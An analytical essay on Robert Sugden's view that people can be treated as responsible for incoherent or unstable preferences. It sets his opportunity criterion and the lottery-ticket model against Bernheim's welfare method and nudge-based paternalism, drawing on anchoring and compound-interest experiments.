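# Treating People as Responsible for Their Own Preferences, Even Incoherent Ones

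## Incoherent preferences and three meanings of responsibility

In normative economics, economists judge policies as better or worse rather than predict their effects. They usually judge a policy's effect on a person by her own preferences. For example, if a commuter would rather have more frequent buses than cheaper ones, then more frequent buses are better for her. This method works only if her preferences fit together, and people's preferences often do not. Jane, a character in Robert Sugden's *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), chooses at 10:00 between pasta and chicken for that evening's meal, and strongly prefers pasta. At 10:30 she gets a chance to reconsider and strongly prefers chicken. Suppose she has learned nothing in between and can give no reason for the change. May anyone correct her, and towards which meal? The question matters more when the choice concerns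 a pension or an operation.

Many economists would say that Jane has made some kind of error, and that a policy-maker should look for the coherent preferences underneath it. Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, holds that one continuing person made both choices and can value being free to make both. Either way, Jane has failed to meet a standard.

### The conditions of coherence

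Economists write x ≽ y when a person likes x at least as much as y. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x (when both hold, she is indifferent). They are transitive if x ≽ z whenever x ≽ y and y ≽ z. Coherent preferences must also be stable over time and unaffected by features of the situation that don't affect what the options are worth.

An example of Sugden's suggests that completeness is a substantive demand on preferences, even though a person who has to choose will choose something. On a hot day he walks into a shop for a newspaper and passes a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks. He is thirsty, but he dislikes sweet drinks. Neither the thirst nor the dislike feels stronger, but they don't feel exactly balanced either, as his reasons would if he were choosing between two identical cans. So he does not prefer the drink, does not prefer going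 without, and is not indifferent. He buys the drink, but Sugden adds that he would have seen the cans and walked past if the shop had put them on a lower shelf, so his choice depends on an irrelevant feature.

Tom, another of Sugden's characters, violates transitivity. He chooses an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. Redescribing the options can remove the cycle. If Tom chooses "an apple when the alternative was an orange" rather than "an apple", he never meets the same option in two different choices, and his preferences count as transitive. But almost any pattern of choice would pass the test if options were described this way, so the redescription helps only if Tom can explain why an apple should be worth more to him beside an orange than beside a pear. As far as anyone can tell, Tom has no such explanation, unlike someone who leaves the last apple in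 the bowl out of politeness.

The reason for insisting on transitivity is that economists want preferences to stand in for value. If x is at least as valuable as y, and y at least as valuable as z, it seems a matter of logic that x is at least as valuable as z. No such logic governs preference, and whether Tom's preferences run in a circle is simply a fact about Tom. (Sugden has doubts even about the logic. "At least as westerly as" looks like a relation of the same kind, and a traveller can go west from London to San Francisco, west again to Tokyo, and west again to London.)

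One could say that Jane has one coherent ranking at 10:00 and another at 10:30, but that would not help the cook. Sugden takes from the philosopher David Gauthier the requirement that preferences be stable under experience and reflection. Jane could still meet this requirement if she changed her mind for a reason, such as hearing at 10:15 that there would be pasta for lunch, but not if she switched only because time had passed.

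### How far people fall short

Behavioural economists have spent decades testing whether people meet these conditions. Sugden reports that when a person faces exactly the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, the chance that she answers differently is roughly 25 per cent. If she tossed a coin each time, it would be 50 per cent. If she picks her favourite with probability p on each occasion, independently, her two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which equals 25 per cent when p is about 85 per cent. The figure is therefore compatible with people having leanings, even fairly strong ones, but not with their consulting a fixed list.

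Sugden cites two studies for the 25 per cent figure, an earlier one that he co-authored and *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme 1994). Subjects in the latter answered 100 pairwise choice questions on two separate occasions, and "within a few minutes" does not obviously describe that design. The figure is best taken as a rough estimate of how noisy such choices are.

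Sugden's other main piece of evidence comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*. Ninety students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened through headphones to an annoying high-pitched sound. Each student turned the first three digits of their social security number into a sum of money, so that 678 became $6.78, and said whether they would hypothetically listen again for 300 seconds for that sum. The students then named the smallest payment they would actually accept for 100, 300 and 600 seconds of the noise. A computer drew a price at random. If the draw was higher than a student's price, the student heard the sound and received the drawn amount; if it was lower, the student got neither. The price a student named affected whether the deal happened but not how much it paid, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating.

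Students whose numbers were below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and students above it asked for $5.76. The difference is 62 per cent, so Sugden's "60 per cent" is a fair report. Yet both groups sensibly asked for more money for longer sounds. And when the students ranked the noise against other nuisances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or finding that the milk was off, their social security numbers made no detectable difference to where they placed it. The students seem to have known how much they disliked the sound but not what that dislike was worth in dollars, so an irrelevant number influenced the amount they asked for.

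Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) reran another experiment from the same paper, in which the irrelevant number was a fixed 10 or 50 cents instead of part of the subject's own identification number. Their 116 students in Bologna asked for an average of 19.60 cents after the low number and 25.20 cents after the high one. This gap of about 29 per cent was smaller than the original 50 per cent, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.253). It also disappeared without a cap on very high answers, which the original experiment had used too. Nobody can reanalyse the original experiment because its data no longer exist.

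Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, objected that the Bologna result was too noisy to count as a failed replication. Nearly half of the valuations were ten cents or less, which left them little room to fall, and the data were consistent with an effect larger than the original. Simonsohn also repeats a version of the experiment with ordinary goods in his class every year, and all three count this among the successful replications.

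Results in the wider literature are also mixed. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) contrast the robust influence of irrelevant numbers in classic estimation tasks with inconsistent results when people state preferences. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large overall effect, with high and low starting numbers pushing answers apart by about 0.8 of a standard deviation. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the starting number is random or when subjects have money at stake. The social security experiment had real payments and a number that was as good as random, so sixty per cent is probably a poor guide to how far an irrelevant number moves prices in general.

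I think this weakens Sugden's argument less than one might expect, because his argument doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

He needs only the weaker claim that the existence of coherent preferences beneath people's choices is a contested hypothesis. He acknowledges that the evidence on whether experience removes such anomalies is mixed.

### Why no single choice looks irrational

Sugden imagines two typical subjects in the noise experiment. Alan's social security number begins with 204, and he asks for $3.55 to listen to the noise. Betty's begins with 835, and she asks for $5.76. Both prices are reasonable, and probably neither of them knows that the number had any influence. An observer who met Alan alone would see nothing wrong with his answer. The fault shows up only when someone compares the two groups, or asks what Alan would have said with Betty's number. The same is true of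 Tom and Jane, since there is nothing wrong in itself with taking a pear or wanting chicken.

Sugden goes a step further and calls such preferences arational, meaning that reason neither requires nor forbids them. If it is reasonable to ask for either $3.55 or $5.76, it is hard to see what rule Alan breaks when an accidental influence leads him to choose one of them.

A longer record of one person's choices may not reveal the problem either. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one more or less by accident, and then keep later choices consistent with it. For example, a shopper might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. Once she has agreed, for whatever reason, to pay $25 for the average bottle, she will certainly pay $25 for the rare one, and she will keep to that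 order in every later price she names. If she remembered all her past choices and accepted transitivity, she would never violate it, but her prices could still rest on an accident. Anyone who hopes to correct her may therefore find no mistaken purchase to point to and no correct price to suggest instead.

### Advice to a planner and advice to citizens

Whether the lack of a correct price is a problem depends on who is asking for advice. A planner wants a single verdict on what is best for society. An economist advising the planner therefore needs a measure of Jane's good, which can't be derived from her two answers. Sugden instead takes what he calls a contractarian standpoint. He addresses citizens and looks for proposals that each of them can value from his or her own point of view, without adding the results into a total. Jane has to consider whether she would rather live under an arrangement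 that lets her switch meals, perhaps for a fee, or one in which somebody else decides which of her choices counts. She can answer this without settling which meal is better for her, and her answer may be steady even though her taste in dinners is not. Her answer need not always favour more freedom, and Sugden says he might himself support laws that stop people from making decisions with serious long-term consequences while drunk. A weakness of this approach is that citizens may disagree about such arrangements, and Sugden grants that not everyone shares his liking for open options.

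### Ownership, authority and liability

Someone who agrees with Sugden will be inclined to say that Jane is responsible for her choices. "Responsible" can mean three different things, and people easily shift from one meaning to another.

Ownership is the claim that a choice properly belongs to the person who made it. In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), the philosopher Gary Watson used the word attributability for a closely related idea. On his account, conduct is attributable to a person when it expresses ends or values that she has made her own, so that others can appraise her for it. Making the choice is not enough to meet Watson's condition, and the noise experiment shows where this could matter. Alan's dislike of the sound is his by any test, but it is much less clear whether the figure of $3.55 expresses anything about him.

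Authority is the claim that a choice gives other people reason not to override or correct it. Liability is the claim that the chooser, not other people, should bear the burdens that result from the choice. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon separated attributability from what he called substantive responsibility. Substantive responsibility concerns what people owe to one another, and so whether a person can fairly demand that others relieve him of a burden. Liability is a judgement of this second kind, and Scanlon argued that it does not follow from an action's being the person's own.

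The case of an uninsured motorcyclist shows that someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. The motorcyclist knows that riding is dangerous and can afford medical insurance, but he decides against it and then breaks his spine in a crash. Nobody forced or deceived him, so the decision was his. A legislator can agree with all of this and still vote to make insurance compulsory, because the rider's later self will need the cover or because hospitals will end up with the bill. She then accepts ownership but denies authority. Her opponent may accept authority but deny liability, holding that the state had no right to make the man buy insurance and that a hospital must now treat him at public expense, because the injury is terrible and the cost, spread over all taxpayers, is small. Neither position is contradictory, though the opponent owes taxpayers an explanation of why they should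 pay for a decision they had no power to prevent.

A person can also be liable for a choice without having authority over it. Suppose the legislator wins and the man breaks the law by riding uninsured. If the state then sends him the hospital bill, it charges him for a choice it refused to respect.

If the motorcyclist's preferences are inconsistent, he might buy a policy on Monday and, having learned nothing new, cancel it on Tuesday for a small fee. On Sugden's approach, a sovereign consumer may change his mind provided that he is willing to pay the price of doing so. Both decisions are the man's own, so the insurer should let him cancel and he should pay the fee. If he crashes on Wednesday, the same reasoning would appear to leave him with the hospital bill too. That is far harder to accept, since he might as easily have cancelled a day later. Sugden's own examples concern fruit, dinners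 and cold drinks, where people can bear the consequences of their choices without much hardship.

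## Sugden's account of the responsible person

In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden imagines reading on a summer Friday that Saturday will be sunny. He plans to clean the patio, tidy the shed and weed the flower beds. Saturday's weather is as forecast, but when he feels the warmth he heads for the coast instead and orders crab sandwiches on a café veranda. The owner has plenty of crab because she read the same forecast on Friday, expected people to come on impulse, and bought extra for customers who did not yet know they would want it.

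Sugden knew nothing on Saturday that he hadn't known on Friday, so his preferences were as unstable as Jane's. But few people would call the trip a mistake or think the owner should have helped him stick to the weeding. He can regard both the plan and the trip as his own. In his account, the continuing person is the one human being who makes all the choices of a life, whatever preferences each choice expresses. A responsible agent is a continuing person who identifies with his past, present and future actions and accepts their consequences.

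The view's main strength is that it fits so much of ordinary life. Shoppers, diners and travellers often change their minds for no reason they could state, and mostly do not wish that someone had stopped them. An economist who cannot find a coherent preference to satisfy can still offer such people something they value, the chance to get what they want when they want it.

### How the view developed

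Sugden circulated a working paper called *The responsibility criterion* in 2003. He published it in 2004 as *The opportunity criterion*, but still rested the argument on an intuition that opportunity and responsibility have moral value. Both versions address the worry that if a person's preferences shift for no reason, a trader could sell her something, buy it back for less, and repeat this until she has nothing left. Economists call this a money pump. Sugden modelled an economy in which rational traders compete to profit from inconsistent consumers, and suggested that competition makes the overall effect of money pumps benign.

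Sugden later built a model with Ben McQuillin, described in his essay about the café, that makes this easier to see. Each consumer starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for everything else he might consume, and has two periods to use them up. In the first period he wants to spend a quarter of his budget on wine and plans as if he will feel the same later. In the second he wants to spend three quarters of it on wine. Without traders, the price of wine rises from a third of a unit of money to three units, and everyone drinks half a unit in each period. If there are traders who foresee the swing, they buy wine early to sell it later, and competition among them drives the price to one unit of money in both periods. Each consumer then sells half a unit of wine in the first period and buys half a unit in the second at the same price. He has reversed his decision at no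 cost, and in each period he consumed more of what he then wanted.

The result depends on traders predicting perfectly and competing away all their profit. Real dealers keep a margin, so a consumer who sells something and buys it back usually loses a little. But the model shows that inconsistency need not ruin people, and that a market can serve someone who changes his mind without anyone deciding which of his preferences was correct.

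In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2006), Sugden turned to the consumer's own point of view and asked how one person can value the freedom to act inconsistently. He extended his answer to decisions with any number of stages in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable* (2007). By 2010, in *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, he was describing people as responsible rather than rational agents. His book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) combines these ideas. In *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, a review of the book, Mitrouchev explains that the book's standard for judging policy represents the interests of people who identify at each moment with all their past and future actions. Sugden's article *The community of advantage* (2019) states that standard as the Individual Opportunity Criterion, under which more opportunity for each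 citizen is better than less from that citizen's own viewpoint, and chances to change one's mind count as opportunity.

Sugden's claim became more modest over these years. In 2004 he appealed to moral value, but in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021) he denied that he was trying to say what matters morally. He has also described his papers as interim reports and does not promise that they form one consistent position. The 2006 paper contains the fullest argument, which concerns a man called Joe.

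### Joe's problem

Joe can buy a lottery ticket for £11 in period 1 and, if he does, sell it back for £9 in period 2. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, so its expected winnings are £10. The draw takes place in period 3. In each period Joe is equally likely to be happy or unhappy, regardless of his mood in other periods, and he cannot predict which he will be. Sugden relies on psychological evidence that people tend to take more risks when they are unhappy. When Joe is unhappy, he would rather have the ticket than £11, and when he is happy, he would rather have £9 than the ticket.

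Joe is unhappy at the start of the story. Sugden gives each outcome two expected utilities, the first for unhappy Joe and the second for happy Joe. Not buying the ticket is worth 0, 0, buying it and selling it back is worth −1, −1, and buying and holding it is worth 2, −2. (These figures come from Sugden's diagram; in his text he swaps the values for selling and holding.) Whether happy or unhappy, Joe would therefore rather not buy the ticket than buy it and sell it back, since he would lose £2 and have nothing to show for it.

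We can work out what Joe will do by starting with his last choice. In period 2, happy Joe will sell, because −1 is better than −2, and unhappy Joe will hold, because 2 is better than −1. Buying is therefore worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 to unhappy Joe in period 1. This is better than 0, so he buys. He would act the same way if he never looked ahead. Half the time, he will sell the ticket back and lose £2.

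Someone who wanted to protect Joe from this could forbid him to sell the ticket back or forbid him to buy it. In each of his two moods, Joe values the three arrangements as follows.

| Arrangement | Value to unhappy Joe | Value to happy Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Joe may buy and may sell back | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Joe may buy but may not sell back | 2 | −2 |
| Joe may not buy | 0 | 0 |

Happy Joe's −1.5 is the average of −1, when he gets the chance to sell, and −2, when he stays unhappy and holds. Unhappy Joe likes the ban on resale best, and happy Joe likes the ban on buying best, so each ranks a restriction on the other above complete freedom.

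Economists often analyse such cases with a multiple-selves model, which treats one person in different moods as several agents with different preferences. If only stable preferences can serve as a standard of value, the only interests that can count in this model are those of unhappy Joe and happy Joe, and freedom is best for neither of them.

Joe might have a higher-order preference, a preference about which of his preferences to act on. If he would rather be guided by his caution, he should want the ban on buying, because he regards his purchases as weakness of will. If he identifies with his taste for risk instead, he should want the ban on resale. Only complete freedom lets him buy and then sell, and either way he must disown one of those two actions. Someone suggested to Sugden that Joe might prefer to be a spontaneous person who acts on the mood of the moment. Sugden replied that this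 isn't a higher-order preference in the usual sense, since Joe wouldn't be choosing between the two sets of preferences. He suspected that a good analysis of spontaneity would look much like his own theory.

Averaging the two selves' utilities doesn't help either. Give unhappy Joe's utility a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and happy Joe's a weight of 1 − α. Complete freedom is then worth 2α − 1.5, the ban on resale 4α − 2, and the ban on buying 0. Freedom is at least as good as the ban on resale only if α is 0.25 or less, and at least as good as the ban on buying only if α is 0.75 or more. No weight meets both conditions, because freedom gives Joe equal chances of holding the ticket and of taking a loss worth −1 to both selves. That gamble is better than holding the ticket for certain only if holding it is worse than −1, and in that case Joe would do better not to buy.

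### Joe as whoever is choosing

Sugden treats the continuing Joe as composed of whichever selves act, rather than looking for a Joe who stands above the moods. When unhappy Joe buys or happy Joe sells, the continuing Joe is doing what he wants. Looking back, he can admit that he bought high and sold low, and still say that he did what he wanted each time and that neither action was the work of an alien self.

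In the essay on entrepreneurship, Sugden divides responsibility between the selves more explicitly. Each self is responsible for the decisions of its own period and recognises that the others had or will have authority in theirs. He therefore counts only a self's preferences over things it can choose. In the wine model, for example, he first gives the consumer preferences about how much wine he will drink later, then replaces these with preferences about how much he will hand on to his later self. This removes much of the conflict between the selves by definition. But people often care now about what they will do later, so Sugden has to argue, as he does elsewhere, that they can reasonably leave those concerns out when they judge economic institutions.

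Sugden also has to express the value of freedom without appealing to a single set of preferences. Joe's possible outcomes are x, in which he keeps his money and has no ticket; y, in which he has no ticket and is £2 poorer; and z, in which he has the ticket and is £11 poorer. (Sugden's text gives £9 for z, but a Joe who holds the ticket has paid £11 for it.) Sugden calls the preferences Joe might have his potential preferences, and assumes that each is complete and transitive. One outcome weakly dominates another if every potential preference ranks it at least as high, and strictly dominates it if the other does not also weakly dominate it. Unhappy Joe ranks z above x above y, and happy Joe ranks x above y above z. So x strictly dominates y, but neither x nor y dominates z or is dominated by it, because unhappy Joe ranks z above both and happy Joe ranks it below both.

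Sugden then describes each arrangement as a set of sets. Each inner set is an option in period 1, and its members are what Joe can choose from in period 2 if he takes that option. Complete freedom is {{x}, {y, z}}, because Joe gets x if he doesn't buy and chooses between y and z if he does. The ban on resale is {{x}, {z}}, and the ban on buying is {{x}}.

The Dominance Extension Rule extends dominance from outcomes to sets. A set R weakly dominates a set S if and only if, for every item in S, some item in R weakly dominates it. The same definition applies to sets of sets, sets of those, and so on for as many periods as the problem has. The result for Joe follows in three steps.

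1. {y, z} strictly dominates {z}. The z in the smaller set has a match in the larger one. Nothing in {z} matches y, however, because happy Joe prefers y to z.
2. {{x}, {y, z}} strictly dominates {{x}, {z}}. The {x} in the second matches the {x} in the first, and by step 1 {y, z} dominates {z}. In the other direction, {y, z} has no match: {z} fails by step 1, and {x} fails because unhappy Joe prefers z to x.
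3. {{x}, {z}} strictly dominates {{x}}, since it contains everything in {{x}} and also {z}, which {x} does not dominate. The relation is transitive, so complete freedom strictly dominates the ban on buying as well.

Freedom is therefore best for the continuing Joe under this rule. The rule doesn't treat every extra option as a gain. If Joe could choose between x and y at a single moment, adding y would have no value, because no version of Joe would take it. Similarly, a single choice among x, y and z would be no better than a choice between x and z. The option y has value only after Joe has bought the ticket, when x is no longer available and happy Joe would be glad to have y. The rule is also sensitive to money, since a full refund of £11 would give Joe {{x}, {x, z}}, which strictly dominates the arrangement with the £9 refund.

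### What the proof establishes

The proof uses Joe's changing attitude to risk only to show that freedom is strictly better than either ban, rather than equally good. Any outcome weakly dominates itself, so if S is part of R, every item in S has a match in R, and R weakly dominates S whatever the items are. Under the Dominance Extension Rule, adding an option can therefore never make an arrangement worse. Anyone who accepts the rule must accept that neither ban could be an improvement, whatever Joe's moods or the price of the ticket.

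The proof does not depend on probabilities or on the size of each utility. If Joe never looks ahead and his bad mood always lifts by period 2, he will buy the ticket and sell it back every time, at a certain loss of £2, but the ranking will be the same. Or suppose a new lottery runs every week, with two fresh moods each time. Joe will be unhappy and then happy in about thirteen weeks of the year, which will cost him £26 on average. He may think this a fair price for doing as he likes, but he could also think it a waste of money, and the proof would not show him to be mistaken.

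Other rules are just as coherent. Joe could consider an arrangement defective if his moods might lead him to an outcome that every version of him ranks below another he could have had. Both bans pass this test, but complete freedom fails it because he might end up with y when he could have had x. A person who judges arrangements this way cares about where his choices lead, whereas Sugden's Joe cares about having each choice available when he comes to it.

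None of this refutes Sugden, who concludes only that people who like this kind of freedom can endorse it coherently, knowing what it involves. That was worth proving because the multiple-selves model had seemed to leave no one for whom the freedom could be valuable. But the proof is not evidence that interfering with Joe makes him worse off.

### Self-command and self-constraint

The rule implies that the chance to restrict oneself has no value. Suppose that, before period 1, someone offers Joe a choice among all three arrangements. Complete freedom weakly dominates the other two, so a menu containing all three is exactly as good as a menu containing freedom alone, and Joe shouldn't pay anything to have the bans on offer. Sugden accepts that this follows unavoidably from his conception of value, and proves it more generally in the 2007 paper.

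Joe need not follow every passing mood. Self-command is keeping a resolution by willpower. If unhappy Joe buys the ticket, resolves to keep it, and then keeps it in a happy mood when he could take the £9 instead, he exercises self-command, and complete freedom allows him to do so. Self-constraint is imposing an external limit on one's later options, as Joe would if he got the seller to promise never to take the ticket back. A responsible agent may practise self-command, but on Sugden's ideal he has no wish for self-constraint.

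Markets also make self-constraint difficult. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), Sugden points out that firms will sell constraints to people who want them, and will also sell the same people ways to escape once they change their minds. If the lottery shop keeps its promise, another dealer may offer Joe £9. Enforcing the constraint could then require a law against a trade that both sides want. Sugden thinks the important question for public policy is whether Joe's earlier wish could justify such a law.

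Mitrouchev shows how awkward this result is with an example from the 2018 book. Another Jane can choose fruit or cake today and again tomorrow, and she would like to remove tomorrow's cake. In the set notation, she prefers {{fruit, cake}, {fruit}} to {{fruit, cake}, {fruit, cake}}, where the inner sets are successive days' menus rather than alternative first moves as in Joe's case. The opportunity criterion ranks the two the other way round. Yet a liberal who respects Jane's choices because they are hers seems bound to respect this one too. Sugden concedes in a reply to his critic Christian Schubert that some people do want outside constraints and that the criterion may need amending for them, though he regards such cases as exceptional.

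In the 2006 paper, Sugden sketches how to handle the exceptions. Sometimes a person disavows a preference, meaning that on reflection he rejects it even though he expects to feel it again. Sugden would then treat the action as another person's and analyse a game between the continuing person and a transient, alien self. This is sensible, but it makes the account depend again on a person's reflective judgement about his own preferences, because the continuing person now consists of whichever selves act, except any he has disavowed. Joe is responsible for what he does in his moods as long as he doesn't reject them, even if he doesn't approve of them.

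A person can own their future choices and still care what those choices will be. In the 2015 paper, Sugden says that the continuing self delegates future decisions to its future self, which may act on a whim, think hard about its reasons, or act on tastes the person has deliberately cultivated in the meantime.

### Why he does not ask for reasons

A critic might object that Joe should care about getting something worth having, not about satisfying a preference for which he can give no reason. Sugden thinks this demands too much. Because he addresses citizens and not a judge of the social good, he asks whether a claim about what people value is credible and whether it can be stated coherently. The proof about Joe deals with coherence. On credibility, Sugden says that he values being able to satisfy his desires as he feels them and finds that this judgement survives reflection. He sees the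 same attitude in the old business maxim that the customer is always right.

In his 2021 reply to critics, Sugden uses an analogy to show that a person can value opportunity without knowing what she will do with it. A 30-year-old is choosing a pension plan. She may one day want to take a world cruise, pay for care if she develops dementia, help her children buy homes, or leave her money to a charity for stray dogs. She needn't decide now which of these matters most. A financial adviser can tell her that, other things being equal, a larger pension is in her interest, without making any deep judgement about what is important in her life. Sugden wants economists to advise citizens about markets in the same way.

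The analogy works well against anyone who thinks that an economist must know a person's true preferences before giving advice, but it does less to support the claim that constraints have no value. Many pension plans prevent savers from withdrawing their money before a certain age, and some savers are glad of it. Under the Dominance Extension Rule, a plan that pays the same pension and also allows withdrawals at 35 can't be worse than the locked one. A 30-year-old who doubts that she would leave the money alone may reasonably disagree, because having fewer options at 35 could leave her with more at 70.

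### Which kind of responsibility he claims

Sugden clearly holds that Joe's purchase and sale are both Joe's own choices, whatever moods led to them. In the 2021 paper he describes autonomy as a person's own sense of being in control of her actions. She need not approve of the preferences that move her, so this condition is weaker than Watson's. Sugden asks what, other than ordinary human psychology, could have governed his choices.

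Sugden's claim about authority is more limited. Authority is strong within one life, since each self must let the others decide in their own periods. Between people, it depends on what citizens would accept. Geoffrey Brennan and Hartmut Kliemt read him as saying that others should honour a person's actions simply because they are hers. Sugden replied that this answers a moral observer's question, whereas he is advising citizens about what to ask of their governments. On his view, someone who thinks Joe's purchase is foolish should try to persuade Joe. His main complaint against paternalists in the 2019 article is that they address their arguments to a self-appointed guardian instead.

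Citizens also vote, which creates a difficulty for Sugden's account. He finds it quite believable that the people of a small town would vote to protect their traditional shops and then drive to a new hypermarket. The same continuing people make both choices, so the fact that the choices are their own doesn't settle which should prevail. Sugden says he is advising people as buyers and sellers, and that he doesn't regard what they want in that role as more authoritative than what they want as voters. His account therefore gives Joe grounds for objecting to an official who overrules him for his own good, but much weaker grounds for objecting to a restriction that Joe himself voted for.

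Sugden would have Joe bear the £2 that his change of mind costs. Sugden's responsible agent goes further and follows something like the maxim attributed to Disraeli, never to complain and never to explain. He regards his reasons as nobody else's business and the results as his own responsibility. But a resolution not to complain is different from a rule that allows other people to refuse help, and in 2015 Sugden wondered whether he had been wrong to present this ideal so uncritically and to tie it to a criterion meant for everyone. He also does not think that people must bear every loss they suffer in a market. In the 2019 article he argues that citizens will keep supporting markets only if each can expect to share in the gains, which typically requires some form of social insurance, although full insurance against undeserved losses would stop markets from working.

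## The case for correcting incoherent choices

Joe's moods change, but he always understands what his lottery ticket costs and what it might win. Many other people who choose inconsistently misunderstand their options. A diner who orders a dish because she misread the menu would probably thank a waiter for telling her, and economists who want policy to correct some choices start from cases like hers.

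Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, gave this view its best-known slogan when they wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that policy should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". One of their examples is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is at eye level. The manager has to put something there, and if her customers would choose fruit when they thought about it properly, she can put fruit there and leave the cake on a lower shelf for anyone who wants it. She has to judge what her customers would want if they made no errors, but she doesn't have to decide what a good life is.

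Economists use the term "latent preferences" for the coherent preferences that a person supposedly has beneath errors of information, attention, reasoning or self-control. The phrase "as judged by themselves" refers to these preferences, and so to judgements that the customers may never have made.

Some economists try to calculate latent preferences from inconsistent choices. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) describes how Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker did this for choices involving risk. They used a model in which people weigh losses more than equal gains and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. They removed both effects and used the remaining preferences as the standard of a person's welfare. But some people may mind losing £10 more than they enjoy winning it, and their choices alone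 cannot show whether this is a bias or part of what they actually prefer.

### Setting mistakes aside

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more cautious method. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim gave it a new justification that doesn't rely on latent preferences. He thinks people probably have no overall ranking in their heads, and that they weigh the parts of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and may weigh them differently each time.

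Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, which concern things a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgements, which concern the means of getting them. He defers to all direct judgements, but defers to indirect ones only when the person is correctly informed.

1. Record what the person chooses from each set of options, and the circumstances in which she chooses, such as the order of the display or how hungry she is.
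2. Set aside any choice that meets two conditions. She pictured the options or their results in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and without that misunderstanding she would have chosen something else.
3. Among the remaining choices, count x as better for her than y only if she never chooses y when x is available.
4. Where the remaining choices conflict, give no verdict.

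In Bernheim's easy case, a woman called Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She looked into both boxes earlier but misremembers the yellow one as holding bananas, so she chooses it. If she looked again, she would take the red one. The economist therefore sets aside her choice and concludes that the red box is better for her, without finding any fault in her taste in fruit. If she had liked pears best, she would have chosen the right box for the wrong reason, and there would be nothing to correct.

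The last two steps leave some inconsistent choices unresolved. If someone with no misunderstanding asks $3 for an object on one occasion and $5 on another, Bernheim concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to her. Jane misunderstood neither the pasta nor the chicken, so the method does not determine which is better for her.

Tom's choices between pairs of fruit ran in a circle. Suppose he also chooses the apple when all three are available. Then he has never chosen an orange when he could have had an apple, or a pear when he could have had an orange, so the method ranks apple above orange and orange above pear. It leaves apple and pear unranked because he chose the pear when offered only those two, but the apple when offered all three. The method removes the circle without anyone telling Tom which fruit he really prefers, although the resulting ranking is neither complete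 nor transitive.

In both cases, an official who followed Bernheim would have no more reason to intervene than one who followed Sugden. Bernheim and Sugden disagree about the second step. Even there, Sugden allows that correcting Norma's choice may be unobjectionable, but he thinks economists stretch the idea of a misunderstanding to cover much harder cases.

### One investment, two descriptions

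Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, applied the method to investments that pay compound interest, which is interest on earlier interest as well as on the original sum. Each subject said how much she would pay today for the proceeds of a sum invested at a daily rate for a number of days. She also said how much she would pay for the equivalent lump sum on the same date, without learning that the two were the same. For example, $10 invested at 2 per cent a day for 36 days grows to 10 × 1.02³⁶, or about $20.40. (The example printed in the paper starts with $5 and ends with roughly $20, but $5 would grow to only about $10.20.)

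Suppose Norma would pay $15 for $20.40 in 36 days. If the same payout is described as $10 growing at compound interest, and she forgets that interest earns interest, she will expect only $17.20. If she discounts this in the same proportion, she will pay about $12.65 for it. Ambuehl and colleagues would take $15 as her correct valuation, because she knows exactly what she will get when she is shown the lump sum, and would use the $2.35 gap to measure how much the misunderstanding could cost her. She buys under either description if the price is below $12.65, and refuses under either if it is above $15. In between, she refuses an investment she would have bought if she had known the payout, and loses at most just under $2.35.

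The economists used this gap to test two versions of a lesson based on a popular investment guide. One was a narrated video. The other split the video into three parts and followed each with practice problems and individual feedback. Both versions raised scores on a test of compound interest and made people willing to pay more for investments described by their interest rate. The two lessons did about equally well on these usual measures, but only the one with practice and feedback improved the average quality of people's decisions.

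Without practice, the video raised valuations generally, including among people who already overestimated how fast money grows. Ambuehl and colleagues then tested the video's rhetoric and substance separately. A version with little more than rhetoric, such as Einstein's supposed praise of compound interest, changed valuations almost as much as the full video but barely affected test scores. A version with the substance and no rhetoric raised test scores but left valuations largely unchanged.

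These results are a warning to anyone who wants to correct other people's choices. An official who knew only that most people underestimate compound growth would have counted the video as a success, even though it had mostly persuaded people to pay more. The paired valuations revealed the failure because they compared each subject's choices with her own valuations rather than with an expert's view of how much she should invest.

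Ambuehl and colleagues also try to allow for other errors. Norma might be too impatient, or doubt that the experimenters will pay. In their simplest model, β is a number below 1 that represents excessive impatience, and π is the probability she assigns to being paid. Correcting both problems would multiply the gap by about 1/(πβ). With β at 0.8 and π at 0.9, the $2.35 becomes about $3.26. The multiplier is the same whichever lesson she takes, so the economists can tell which lesson helps her more without settling whether she is too impatient. Comparing averages across many people requires further assumptions about how different biases are related.

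Sugden agrees that someone who values the two descriptions differently is inconsistent, but he denies that the experiment shows which valuation is correct. He compares the final payout and the rate of return to two languages, and notes that investment firms use both to describe their funds. A person with no training in finance probably doesn't work out a cash flow and then discount it at her personal rate, so she may have no belief about the cash flow for an economist to correct. In his view, Ambuehl and colleagues see that she lacks some mathematics and conclude that she makes mistakes in everyday decisions.

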